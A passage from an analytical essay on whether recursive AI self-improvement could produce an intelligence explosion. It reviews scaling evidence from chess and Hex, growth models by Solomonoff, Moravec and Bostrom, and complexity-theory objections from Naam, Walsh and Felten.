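The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The 88 percent measures how closely strength followed computing power, so it includes the effect of any software improvements made at the same time. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power, whereas Grace tried to separate the effects of computing power and software.

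Direct comparisons of old and new programs suggest that software mattered a lot. One study found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer, several years before Deep Blue reached that level with far more hardware. Regan describes a contest in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware 50 times faster.

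Hsu explains where some of these gains came from. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore all the other replies. If it guesses well which moves to try first, this lets it search about twice as deep for the same effort. Programs can also follow exchanges of pieces to the end before judging a position. In an early test, this worked as well as searching four plies deeper. It multiplied the number of positions by only two to four, while four more plies could multiply it by up to a thousand.

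Grace warned that her sample probably overstates how fast algorithms improve in general, because people notice problems on which progress has been fast and researchers improve what they can measure. For instance, programs for one kind of industrial planning came to her attention because they had roughly doubled in speed every year. Her report also predates most of the recent boom in machine learning, a field in which she found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy. AI Impacts, a research group that later summarised her findings, noted that by 2017 people generally thought progress in the field had sped up.

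### Hex: training, playing and bigger boards

Belle and Deep Blue used their extra compute to search during the game. A program that learns can also use compute beforehand, in training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured both uses in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex is convenient because its rules are the same on boards of any size, and because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which sets an upper limit on the ratings.

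Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program starts from random play and improves by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 versions at various stages of training and rated them by playing versions for the same board size against each other. For each board size, he then found the highest rating reached with a given amount of training compute.

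The curves had the same shape on every board. At first, extra training had no visible effect. Then the rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, until it levelled off at perfect play. While the rating was rising, a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. The improvement was smooth, though Jones had wondered whether there would be sudden jumps, as if a network had hit on a key insight. Results on small boards also predicted those on larger ones well.

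Each step up in board size multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 multiplied it by almost 120,000. This is a measured example of the exponential growth in compute that the limits camp stresses, although even the 9×9 board took less than three hours of training on a single graphics card.

Compute used for training can also replace compute used during play. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training let a program reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search during play, until there was almost no search left to cut. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all of them. But training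 happens once and search is repeated for every move, so training is the better use of compute for a program that will play a lot.

Hex has simple rules, and Jones cautioned that the smoothness might be specific to it. Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros later found a similar relationship between compute and Elo in the games Connect Four and Pentago, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts.

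### The same progress on three scales

So far, all the results for games are in Elo points, and on that scale each extra unit of compute buys less than the one before. These results can illustrate Ord's point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the same progress is linear in Elo but exponential in odds. In the Bradley-Terry model, which lies behind Elo, a player twice as strong as another has odds of two to one against them. Rearranging the Elo formula gives the odds for a lead of x points:

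odds = 10^(x/400)

A hypothetical chess program starts level with an opponent that never improves, and gains 242 rating points from each tenfold increase in computing power, as in the five-field study. Odds here are the program's score divided by the opponent's, again counting a draw as half a point.

| Computing power | Elo lead | Odds | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
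| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6% |

If computing power grows by 38 percent a year, as it did in chess, each row comes about seven years after the last. The program's progress then looks steady when measured by its Elo lead, which rises in a straight line, but explosive when measured by its odds, which quadruple every seven years. It looks nearly finished when measured by its share of points, which almost stops rising because it can't exceed 100 percent.

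Ord's point is about progress over time, and it doesn't by itself show that the returns to compute are large. In chess, ten times the computing power multiplies the odds of winning by four. The odds therefore grow roughly as the 0.6 power of computing power, so returns still diminish, though far less severely than on the Elo scale. In Hex, ten times the compute adds 500 Elo points, which multiplies the odds by about 18. On the odds scale, Hex therefore has increasing rather than diminishing returns until play becomes perfect.

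### What "diminishing returns" can mean

Grace made the general point in 2013 that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on some other, so we can't tell from the evidence whether returns are diminishing until someone names the measure. Edward Felten, writing for CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, used the straight-line rise in chess ratings to cast doubt on Good's intelligence explosion, but his argument needs a reason to measure skill at designing machines on a scale like Elo points rather than one like the odds of winning.

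A claim of diminishing returns has a definite meaning when people care about the measure itself, as farmers do about temperature and oil companies do about the number of dry wells. For a farmer, an improvement of a third of a degree per tenfold increase in computing power is a real but rather modest return. Even then, equal improvements may not be equally valuable. Grace suggests that one more percentage point of accuracy adds more to the usefulness of machine translation at 90 percent than at 30.

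Some findings hold whether ability is scored in Elo or in odds. Perfect play in Hex takes seven times as much training on the next larger board, and ten times as much training replaces about fifteen times as much search. Both findings compare the amounts of computing needed to reach the same level of performance, so the choice of scale doesn't affect them. A ceiling such as perfect play also remains a ceiling on every scale, although the scale can make progress toward it look fast or slow.

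To study whether AI can speed up its own improvement, Grace recommended measuring the output of research in the same units as the input. If AI researchers find a way to train an equally good system with half the compute, they have doubled their effective compute, which they can use for more research. The size of the next doubling is then clear without a scale of intelligence, and the only thing left to measure is how much research it takes.

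## 1985 to 2014: the case that intelligence compounds

Grace recommended measuring research in doublings, but that leaves open who does the research. A faster computer doesn't make a person think faster, but if computers do the research, each improvement adds to the effort that goes into the next one. Between 1985 and 2014, several writers tried to work out whether this feedback would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

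### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, put the loop into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halves about every four years when people do all the research. He then supposed that machines could do computer science as well as people, and that someone spent a fixed sum every year on more of them. In his equations, c is the size of the research community, including both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending, scaled so that R = 1 would buy machines equal to the whole starting community within a year at the starting price.

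dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

In the first equation, money buys researchers. In the second, researchers make computing cheaper at a rate proportional to their number, with the constant set so that the cost halves every four years when c is 1. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more researchers, who make it cheaper still. For any spending above zero, c reaches infinity at a finite date. That takes about 4.5 years with R = 1, 11 years with R = 0.1, and 21.5 years with R = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes it take less than five times as long.

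Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, which he used to represent the world's computer scientists, would cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and 100 million in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from 2025 would bring the infinity 11 years later. The forecast depended on a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take between one and fifty years to develop.

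He didn't believe in the infinity. When one appears in science, he wrote, it usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. He concluded instead that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He worried about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" in technologies that nobody had yet discovered.

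In a better-known version, the researchers get faster instead of more numerous. Chalmers quotes it in *The Singularity* (2010) from a 1996 web essay by Yudkowsky. In the argument, computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AI systems of human ability do that work, each doubling also doubles their speed, so the next takes half as long. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit within four years. Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021 but later marked the essay obsolete.

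The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of work. If each one instead takes 50 percent more work than the last, the second doubling needs three years of work, which researchers at double speed finish in eighteen months. The intervals still shrink, and the limit arrives after eight years instead of four. But if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel out, and speed keeps doubling every two years.

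### Exponents slightly above one

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) asked how far such results depended on generous assumptions. He first assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a fixed number of people produce the knowledge, computer speed doubles at regular intervals, as in Moore's law. If computers produce it at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed becomes infinite in a finite time. If both contribute, growth resembles Moore's law for a long time and then turns sharply upward.

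He thought the multiplying assumption was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then tried a weaker assumption, in which the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so that total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. The model still produced an infinity. When he assumed that total computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, the infinity disappeared and ordinary exponential growth remained.

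In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) reduced the matter to a single equation, dx/dt = xᵖ. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly above 1, x reaches infinity in a finite time. For something that starts out growing at 10 percent a year, that takes 10 years if p is 2, 100 years if p is 1.1 and 1,000 years if p is 1.01. Nobody could tell 1.01 from 1 in real data, so how soon growth gets fast matters more than whether x ever reaches infinity.

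Kurzweil preferred a curve between the two, which he derived from his "law of accelerating returns". *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) explains that a process of improvement becomes more efficient over time, and that its efficiency also brings it more resources. These two effects produce double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Moravec found that dx/dt = x(1 + log x) grows this way and never reaches infinity, although it does if the bracketed term is squared.

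Under double-exponential growth, the doubling time halves at regular intervals. If it starts at two years and halves every decade, it falls to about 17 hours after a century, but it never reaches zero. In Yudkowsky's series it halves after every doubling, so the halvings themselves come faster and faster and pile up before a fixed date. (Ord later called growth that is faster than exponential but has no such date an important and neglected class.)

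### One project or a whole economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* compared a weak feedback loop to a man who buys one bond and spends the interest every year, so his income rises only once. To get compound growth, he would have to keep reinvesting the interest.

Yudkowsky proposed telling the two apart by suddenly changing the output and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. If Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, he guessed, chips would take nineteen months to double in performance instead of eighteen. With computers from ten years in the future, they would take seventeen. If the engineers were instead software running on Intel's chips, with robot hands and sensors that sped up too, chips six doublings more advanced would make progress 64 times faster. He called this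 scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offered it only to show what strong feedback looks like.

One commenter replied that engineers couldn't simulate modern chips on 1998 machines at all. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together and hardly slow down. He admitted he was guessing and asked anyone who worked at Intel to correct him.

Hanson objected that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating, and that Yudkowsky's model left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models. He saw improvement as the sum of many small innovations from all over an economy, so no single project could get far ahead by improving itself. He pointed to the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who had hoped to use better computer tools to build still better ones. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools hadn't sped up his engineering enough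 to keep the loop going.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) summarised a view he attributed to Hanson, noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. On this view, AI systems at first do a small part of the world's intellectual work. They do more of it as they get cheaper, and economic growth speeds up gradually, because AI progress depends mostly on contributions from the whole world.

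"Gradually" could still mean very fast. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes Hanson's history of growth, in which the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another such jump could make it double every month, or even every week. Hanson doubted that one machine would leave everyone else behind, but he thought the economy as a whole could grow explosively, so he doesn't belong with the proponents of limits.

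### Chain reactions and human evolution

Yudkowsky thought economic history was a poor guide because every past invention left the inventors' brains unchanged. Farming, science and computers made people richer and better informed, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain or faster neurons. He argued that an AI could use its gains to make its own mind larger or faster. He called the key quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the extra ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

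He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. Each neutron leads to k new neutrons on average. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Without those delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

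So the length of a cycle matters as much as the growth it produces. An AI that must wait for new chip factories resembles Fermi's pile, while one that can rewrite its software or rent more servers gets its returns at once. Yudkowsky stressed that the reactor was an illustration and proved nothing about AI.

He then described what would happen at different values of k. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Limits proponents expect something close to this, with returns growing only as the logarithm of the effort because most search problems grow exponentially. An AI that invested a million units of work would get back about 14, and reinvesting those 14 would add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", his label for Hanson's view, and if k is far above 1, the result is an explosion.

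His main evidence against the fizzle was human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been exponentially harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It took less than ten times as long. Improvements kept evolving at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that they were running out.

This counts against the idea that returns had already collapsed before the human level. It is weaker evidence about higher levels, because evolution has left no record of them. Years of evolution are also a crude measure of effort, because they ignore population sizes and how strongly conditions favoured intelligence. And only a species that had reached this level could ask the question, so people would find steady progress in their own ancestry even if such progress were very rare. Yudkowsky called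 his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he reached roughly the same conclusion from a longer one.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in three premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. The first is that AI of at least human level will arrive, probably within centuries. The second is that AI beyond the most intelligent human will follow within decades. The third is that this will lead to superintelligence within further decades. He defined superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse.

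The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Copying a brain into software may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. A learning program is extendible, because whoever builds one with human-level intelligence can improve the learning method or let it learn for longer.

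To support his third premise, Chalmers assumed what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If each gain is instead half the one before, intelligence levels off, a possibility that was already the weak point in Good's argument.

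Chalmers defended the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that Turing may have been only slightly better at design than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. If anything, Chalmers argued, a 10 percent increase in design ability should produce a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation.

He saw that the thesis depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. He also gave a version that does without general intelligence. It needs only one ability that feeds on itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. Each part of this version can fail, which gave him three classes of obstacle:

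- Structural obstacles prevent any ability from feeding on itself. Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, people may be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or returns may diminish.
- Correlation obstacles keep the gains in one field. Programming ability might explode without bringing any progress in science or diplomacy.
- Manifestation obstacles stop systems from using abilities they have, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go on.

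The limits camp mostly argues that returns diminish and that fields are poorly correlated. Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle, but he thought that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

Two years later, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that no commentator had concentrated on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that ever smaller gains would converge on a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions required each gain to have at least a fixed size. This answers the logical objection, but McDermott could still deny that gains of that size will continue.

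Chalmers also repeated a teacher's parody of Good's argument, in which a superteacher trains even better teachers, who train better ones still, causing a "teaching explosion". Presumably this fails because a 10 percent better teacher doesn't produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and because human brains have limited capacity. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different. One possible answer is that a designer can enlarge the machine, while a teacher can't enlarge a pupil's brain.

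### Faster or cleverer

Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, distinguished two things that had both been called an "explosion". In a speed explosion, computational resources increase rapidly, while in an intelligence explosion, intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level. He imagined a society of software minds whose computers keep getting faster. If their whole world speeds up evenly, they notice nothing, because their clocks speed up too. To people outside, events soon become too fast to follow and eventually become indistinguishable from noise. In this scenario computing power has exploded, but it isn't obvious that anyone has witnessed an intelligence explosion.

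Chalmers doubted that the acceleration would be so uniform, since some slow processes would remain for comparison. He also thought enough speed might be nearly as good as intelligence. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us, even if its methods were no better than theirs. Yudkowsky was less impressed by speed. He wrote in 2008 that a chimpanzee couldn't do in 100 years what a person does in 95, however similar their genes.

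The value of extra compute therefore depends a lot on whether AI systems already have methods that more time would make productive. Hutter thought today's computers were so far from the physical limits that merely reaching those limits would look much like a true singularity.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compressed the question into a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

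Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The equation is true by definition, so the disagreement is about how the two quantities change.

If the AI does all the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, then how its intelligence grows depends on recalcitrance. In the table, intelligence starts at 1 and initially rises at one unit per unit of time.

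| Recalcitrance | Equation | I at time ½ | I at time 1 | I at time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | 2 | infinite | – |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = I | 1.6 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Rises as I² | dI/dt = 1/I | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though possibly quite slowly. Bostrom had to assume that improvement becomes easier as the system becomes more intelligent to make intelligence reach infinity. In his example, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, and intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

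He justified the assumption with a historical trend. Suppose that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software, while people put in constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I.

### Thorstad's critique and the best answer to it

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad denies that the effort was constant. He cites a study by economists which found that the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also denies that intelligence kept pace with hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad uses the five-field study by Thompson and colleagues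 to make the same point, though the problem with scales that affects chess ratings also applies here.

He considers Bostrom's other reasons for low recalcitrance either modest or speculative. An AI could quickly read the whole Library of Congress, for example, but humanity already has that knowledge, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far". The suggestion that a single software insight might lead straight to superintelligence restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

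Thorstad objects that Chalmers relies on one data point, Turing, from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. An explosion needs proportionate returns through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also infers design ability from intelligence, though some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers.

Thorstad argues that accelerating growth seldom lasts. A 1960 model projected an infinite world population by 2026, but growth slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Good ideas also get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks limit growth too. If nine tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process runs at most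 ten times faster. He concludes that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim and needs far stronger evidence than its defenders have offered.

The best answer starts from Thorstad's concession that some models predict explosive growth even with diminishing research productivity built in. This is possible because any exponent above 1 in Moravec's equation produces explosive growth. The eighteenfold figure can even support the case for explosive growth. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings from 1971 to 2014, so each took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. In Yudkowsky's series, where researchers double in speed each time, adding that rise in difficulty moves the limit from four years to about 4.7.

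That calculation assumes that researchers on chips twice as fast get twice as much done, and Thorstad's other objections apply to this assumption. Suppose instead that each doubling of speed adds only as much research ability as the original team had, so that ability goes from one to two to three rather than one to two to four. With the same 14 percent, the time per doubling falls from two years to just under eight months by the seventh doubling, and after the eighth it starts to lengthen.

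## 2014 to 2019: the argument from computational complexity

Technologists and computer scientists began looking for rising difficulty in complexity theory ten years before Thorstad looked for it in historical records. They argued that if designing a better mind is like finding the shortest route through many cities, the work should get harder so quickly that even a brilliant designer wouldn't get far.

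### Naam's square law

In two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog in early 2014, Naam argued against the "hard takeoff", in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself and becomes godlike almost at once. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* called this scenario almost certainly wrong, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size.

His main example was computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the field began in the 1950s, yet chemists still struggled to simulate how proteins fold or how drugs behave in the body. Modeling atoms exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, which takes far too much computation for anything with more than a few electrons. So chemists use approximations. Even the fastest of these, which are also the least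 accurate, take about N² steps for a system of size N.

Naam then supposed that designing intelligence is an N² problem too. In his example, a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team, and the AI starts designing a successor. Doubling the ability raises the achievable level by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41, which is roughly 70 percent of 2. Naam therefore concluded in the original post that the AI could design only a machine 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

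The essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this can't be right, because the AI could copy itself and so "design" an equally intelligent machine with almost no effort. The calculation also contradicts its own starting point. It assumes that a designer of ability 1 can reach only level 1, although the human team, whose ability is 1, has just reached level 2.

Naam corrected the arithmetic in a later version of the post. If a team of ability 1 can reach level 2, and the effort needed to reach level N rises as N², then a designer of ability x can reach level 2√x. The first AI, at level 2, designs a successor at 2.83, about 40 percent better than itself. That successor's own design is only 19 percent better, and later levels approach 4 but never exceed it, so the AI can at most double its intelligence.

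In the second post, Naam defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and presented a graph by a reader, Paul Baumbart, showing how intelligence would grow under different assumptions about the difficulty of designing smarter minds. Intelligence grew explosively if difficulty rose in proportion to the level of intelligence sought. Under every other assumption it levelled off, and it stayed lowest when difficulty rose exponentially. Naam thought that designing minds could well be exponentially difficult, like modelling quantum systems or finding the exact shortest route for a travelling salesman.

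The table applies the corrected rule to several difficulty curves. The human team is at 1 and the first AI at 2.

| Effort needed to reach level N | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| N to the power 1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
| N to the power 1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 8 |
| N² | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| N³ | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

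Under these rules, any exponent above 1 produces a ceiling, as Naam said, but a ceiling of 2,048 would hardly reassure anyone. The unit is the whole team of original designers, so even the N² curve ends with a single machine four times as capable as that team.

The rules are also strict, because every generation gets the same time and hardware and starts its design from scratch. If each AI instead built on the work of the last, each extra unit of ability would take effort proportional to the current level, and the AI would supply effort in the same proportion. Ability would then rise in a straight line forever, as in the third row of the table for Bostrom's equation. Branwen objects to the fixed budget because the N² curve can equally mean that each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, and an intelligent machine may be able to get more computation. Naam acknowledged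 that his curves left out hardware improvements from Moore's law.

The engineer Bowyer (2017) also guessed that general intelligence is exponentially hard, and estimated that a machine ten times smarter would need a computer about 22,000 times bigger or faster. Naam estimated that computing speed grows by a factor of 100 every ten years. At that rate, computers would become 22,000 times faster in about 22 years.

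Naam also made an argument that didn't depend on complexity theory. Corporations are already far more intelligent than any individual, and some of them work on improving their own intelligence. Intel had tens of thousands of people using probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which helped to design the next ones. Yet chip performance kept doubling at roughly regular intervals. This is decent evidence against a near-instant takeoff, but it doesn't fit the N² curve either, since steady doubling is exponential growth and the curve levels off. Intel and its suppliers kept adding people and money, which the model rules out.

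The novelist William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, accepted that there would be no hard takeoff and offered a further reason. If the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers, it can't test many ideas at once. If it has 1,000 ideas for improving itself, and each takes ten hours of training and two hours of tests, one round of improvement takes 1.4 years. But Hertling thought the world would become unrecognisable anyway. If hardware improves a hundredfold every decade, the same AI needs 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty, when there could be a whole civilisation of such AIs.

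### Walsh's version and Yampolskiy's reply

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicted superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially, and gave six arguments for this doubt, one of them from computational complexity.

He wrote that even exponential progress in computing is not enough for some problems, such as checking every round trip through a set of cities. If computers double in speed every two years, it takes almost nine years of progress to go from 20 cities to 21, and thirteen years to go from 100 to 101. Faster computers do not help at all with undecidable problems, which Church and Turing proved no program can settle in every case.

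Walsh himself noted the main qualification, that much of complexity theory is about worst cases, while much of AI consists of heuristics for problems that are intractable only in the worst case. He replied that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem well, "even approximately". Theorists have proved that for some NP-hard problems, guaranteeing an approximate answer is as hard as guaranteeing an exact one. This limits what any machine can do, but Walsh didn't argue that designing AI is one of those problems.

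He put more weight on the difference between doing a task well and getting better at learning it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, for instance, but people had made all those improvements, and a network that recognises speech better does not help design learning algorithms.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had published nearly the same list of objections a year before Walsh. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) reviewed both lists and found the objections weaker than they had first seemed. He granted that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but argued that a system can be superintelligent without solving them and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He answered Walsh's preferred objection by arguing that a system better than people at everything is by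 definition better at AI research, so it will improve its successors if improvement is possible. He admitted that nobody knows whether it is, and called this probably the strongest of the six objections.

Walsh had also raised the old problem that intelligence would level off if gains halved with each generation. Yampolskiy answered with the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … Its terms keep shrinking, yet the total eventually passes any number. But the total takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. Gains that shrink this way could produce an explosion only if the generations also got shorter very quickly.

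Yampolskiy was less convincing when he suggested that quantum computers would avoid the limits of complexity. Quantum computers are faster on certain problems, but nobody has found a fast quantum algorithm for NP-hard ones, and they can't solve undecidable problems.

### Felten's logarithm

Edward Felten put the argument into an equation in 2018, in the post for Princeton CITP that used the straight line of chess ratings against Good. He asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that a machine's skill as a designer rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Writing I for intelligence and T for time, and choosing units to avoid a constant, the assumption is

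dI/dt = log I

A logarithm changes very slowly. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9 and that of a million is 13.8, so a machine whose intelligence had grown a thousandfold would improve only twice as fast as before. Over any ordinary stretch of time the growth therefore looks like a straight line with slope log I. After a time T, intelligence is T multiplied by a fairly small number, which means that log I isn't much larger than log T. Putting log T in place of the slope gives

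I ≈ T log T

We can check this by substituting T log T into the first equation. The left side, the rate of growth, becomes log T + 1, and the right side becomes log T + log(log T). When T is 1,000, these are 7.9 and 8.8, and as T grows the difference becomes negligible relative to either side. Intelligence therefore grows only slightly faster than a straight line. It rises by an average of 2.3 per unit of time over the first 10 units, 4.6 over the first 100 and 6.9 over the first 1,000.

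The derivation is sound, but the result depends on Felten's assumption that a design effort of a given quality adds a fixed amount to intelligence. Suppose it instead raises intelligence by a fixed percentage, which is how people usually describe progress in chips and software. Then the percentage growth rate, rather than the absolute increase per unit of time, is proportional to log I, and the same assumption about designers leads to double-exponential growth. Starting from 2, intelligence reaches about 5.7 after three units of time in Felten's version and 1.1 million in the percentage version.

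Readers raised a similar objection to his use of chess ratings, and he answered them in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that the choice of scale matters and said the question is which scale is most natural. He chose Elo for chess because the United States Chess Federation, which had no stake in the debate about AI, divides players into classes 200 points wide. This is a reasonable defence of Elo for chess, but it doesn't extend to the case that matters, skill at designing minds, because that skill has no accepted scale.

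Felten had earlier written in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments, writing that the growth rate of the human population had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and finally 1 percent.

Felten called it "very plausible" that machine design is like chess, but didn't claim to have shown it. He concluded that proponents of an explosion have the burden of proof, because Good had said that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, a claim that one plausible counterexample is enough to call into question.

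### The argument in eight steps

None of these writers spelled out every step from theorems about computation to a prediction about the world. Branwen filled in the gaps in order to attack them. Slightly shortened, the reconstruction runs as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in difficult complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
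3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. The reward for solving a slightly larger problem is only slightly greater.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. The arrival of intelligent machines will therefore make little difference in the long run.

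Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five premises questionable or false. Naam and Felten might not accept all eight steps as their own argument, since both wrote mainly about the speed of self-improvement, while steps 4 to 8 are about effects on the world. The list still helps show what a purely theoretical argument would have to establish.

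### Hard in theory, manageable in practice

The first two steps rely on theorems about methods that find the exact best answer for every input, which people seldom need. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that even when a general problem is hard, a particular case of it may be solvable in some other way, for example by using a regularity in that case.

The true-or-false formulas that Cook studied are a good example. Planning software can translate a planning problem into such a formula and look for values that make it true. One planner that Branwen cites solved a formula with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, without ever having to undo a choice. Trying every combination would have meant 2 to the power of 20 million attempts. The formula was easy to solve despite its size because it came from an orderly problem about scheduling satellites.

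Accepting a nearly optimal answer also helps. By 2007, researchers had found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. They didn't know the shortest route, but they had proved a lower limit on its length. Eliminating the last fraction of a percent can take more computation than getting that close.

A program can also save time by making random choices, if its users accept a small risk of error. One standard test for prime numbers wrongly passes a number that isn't prime at most a quarter of the time, so twenty independent runs reduce the risk to less than one in a trillion. A computer fault is then more likely than a wrong answer from the test itself. But nobody has shown that random choices make NP-hard problems easy.

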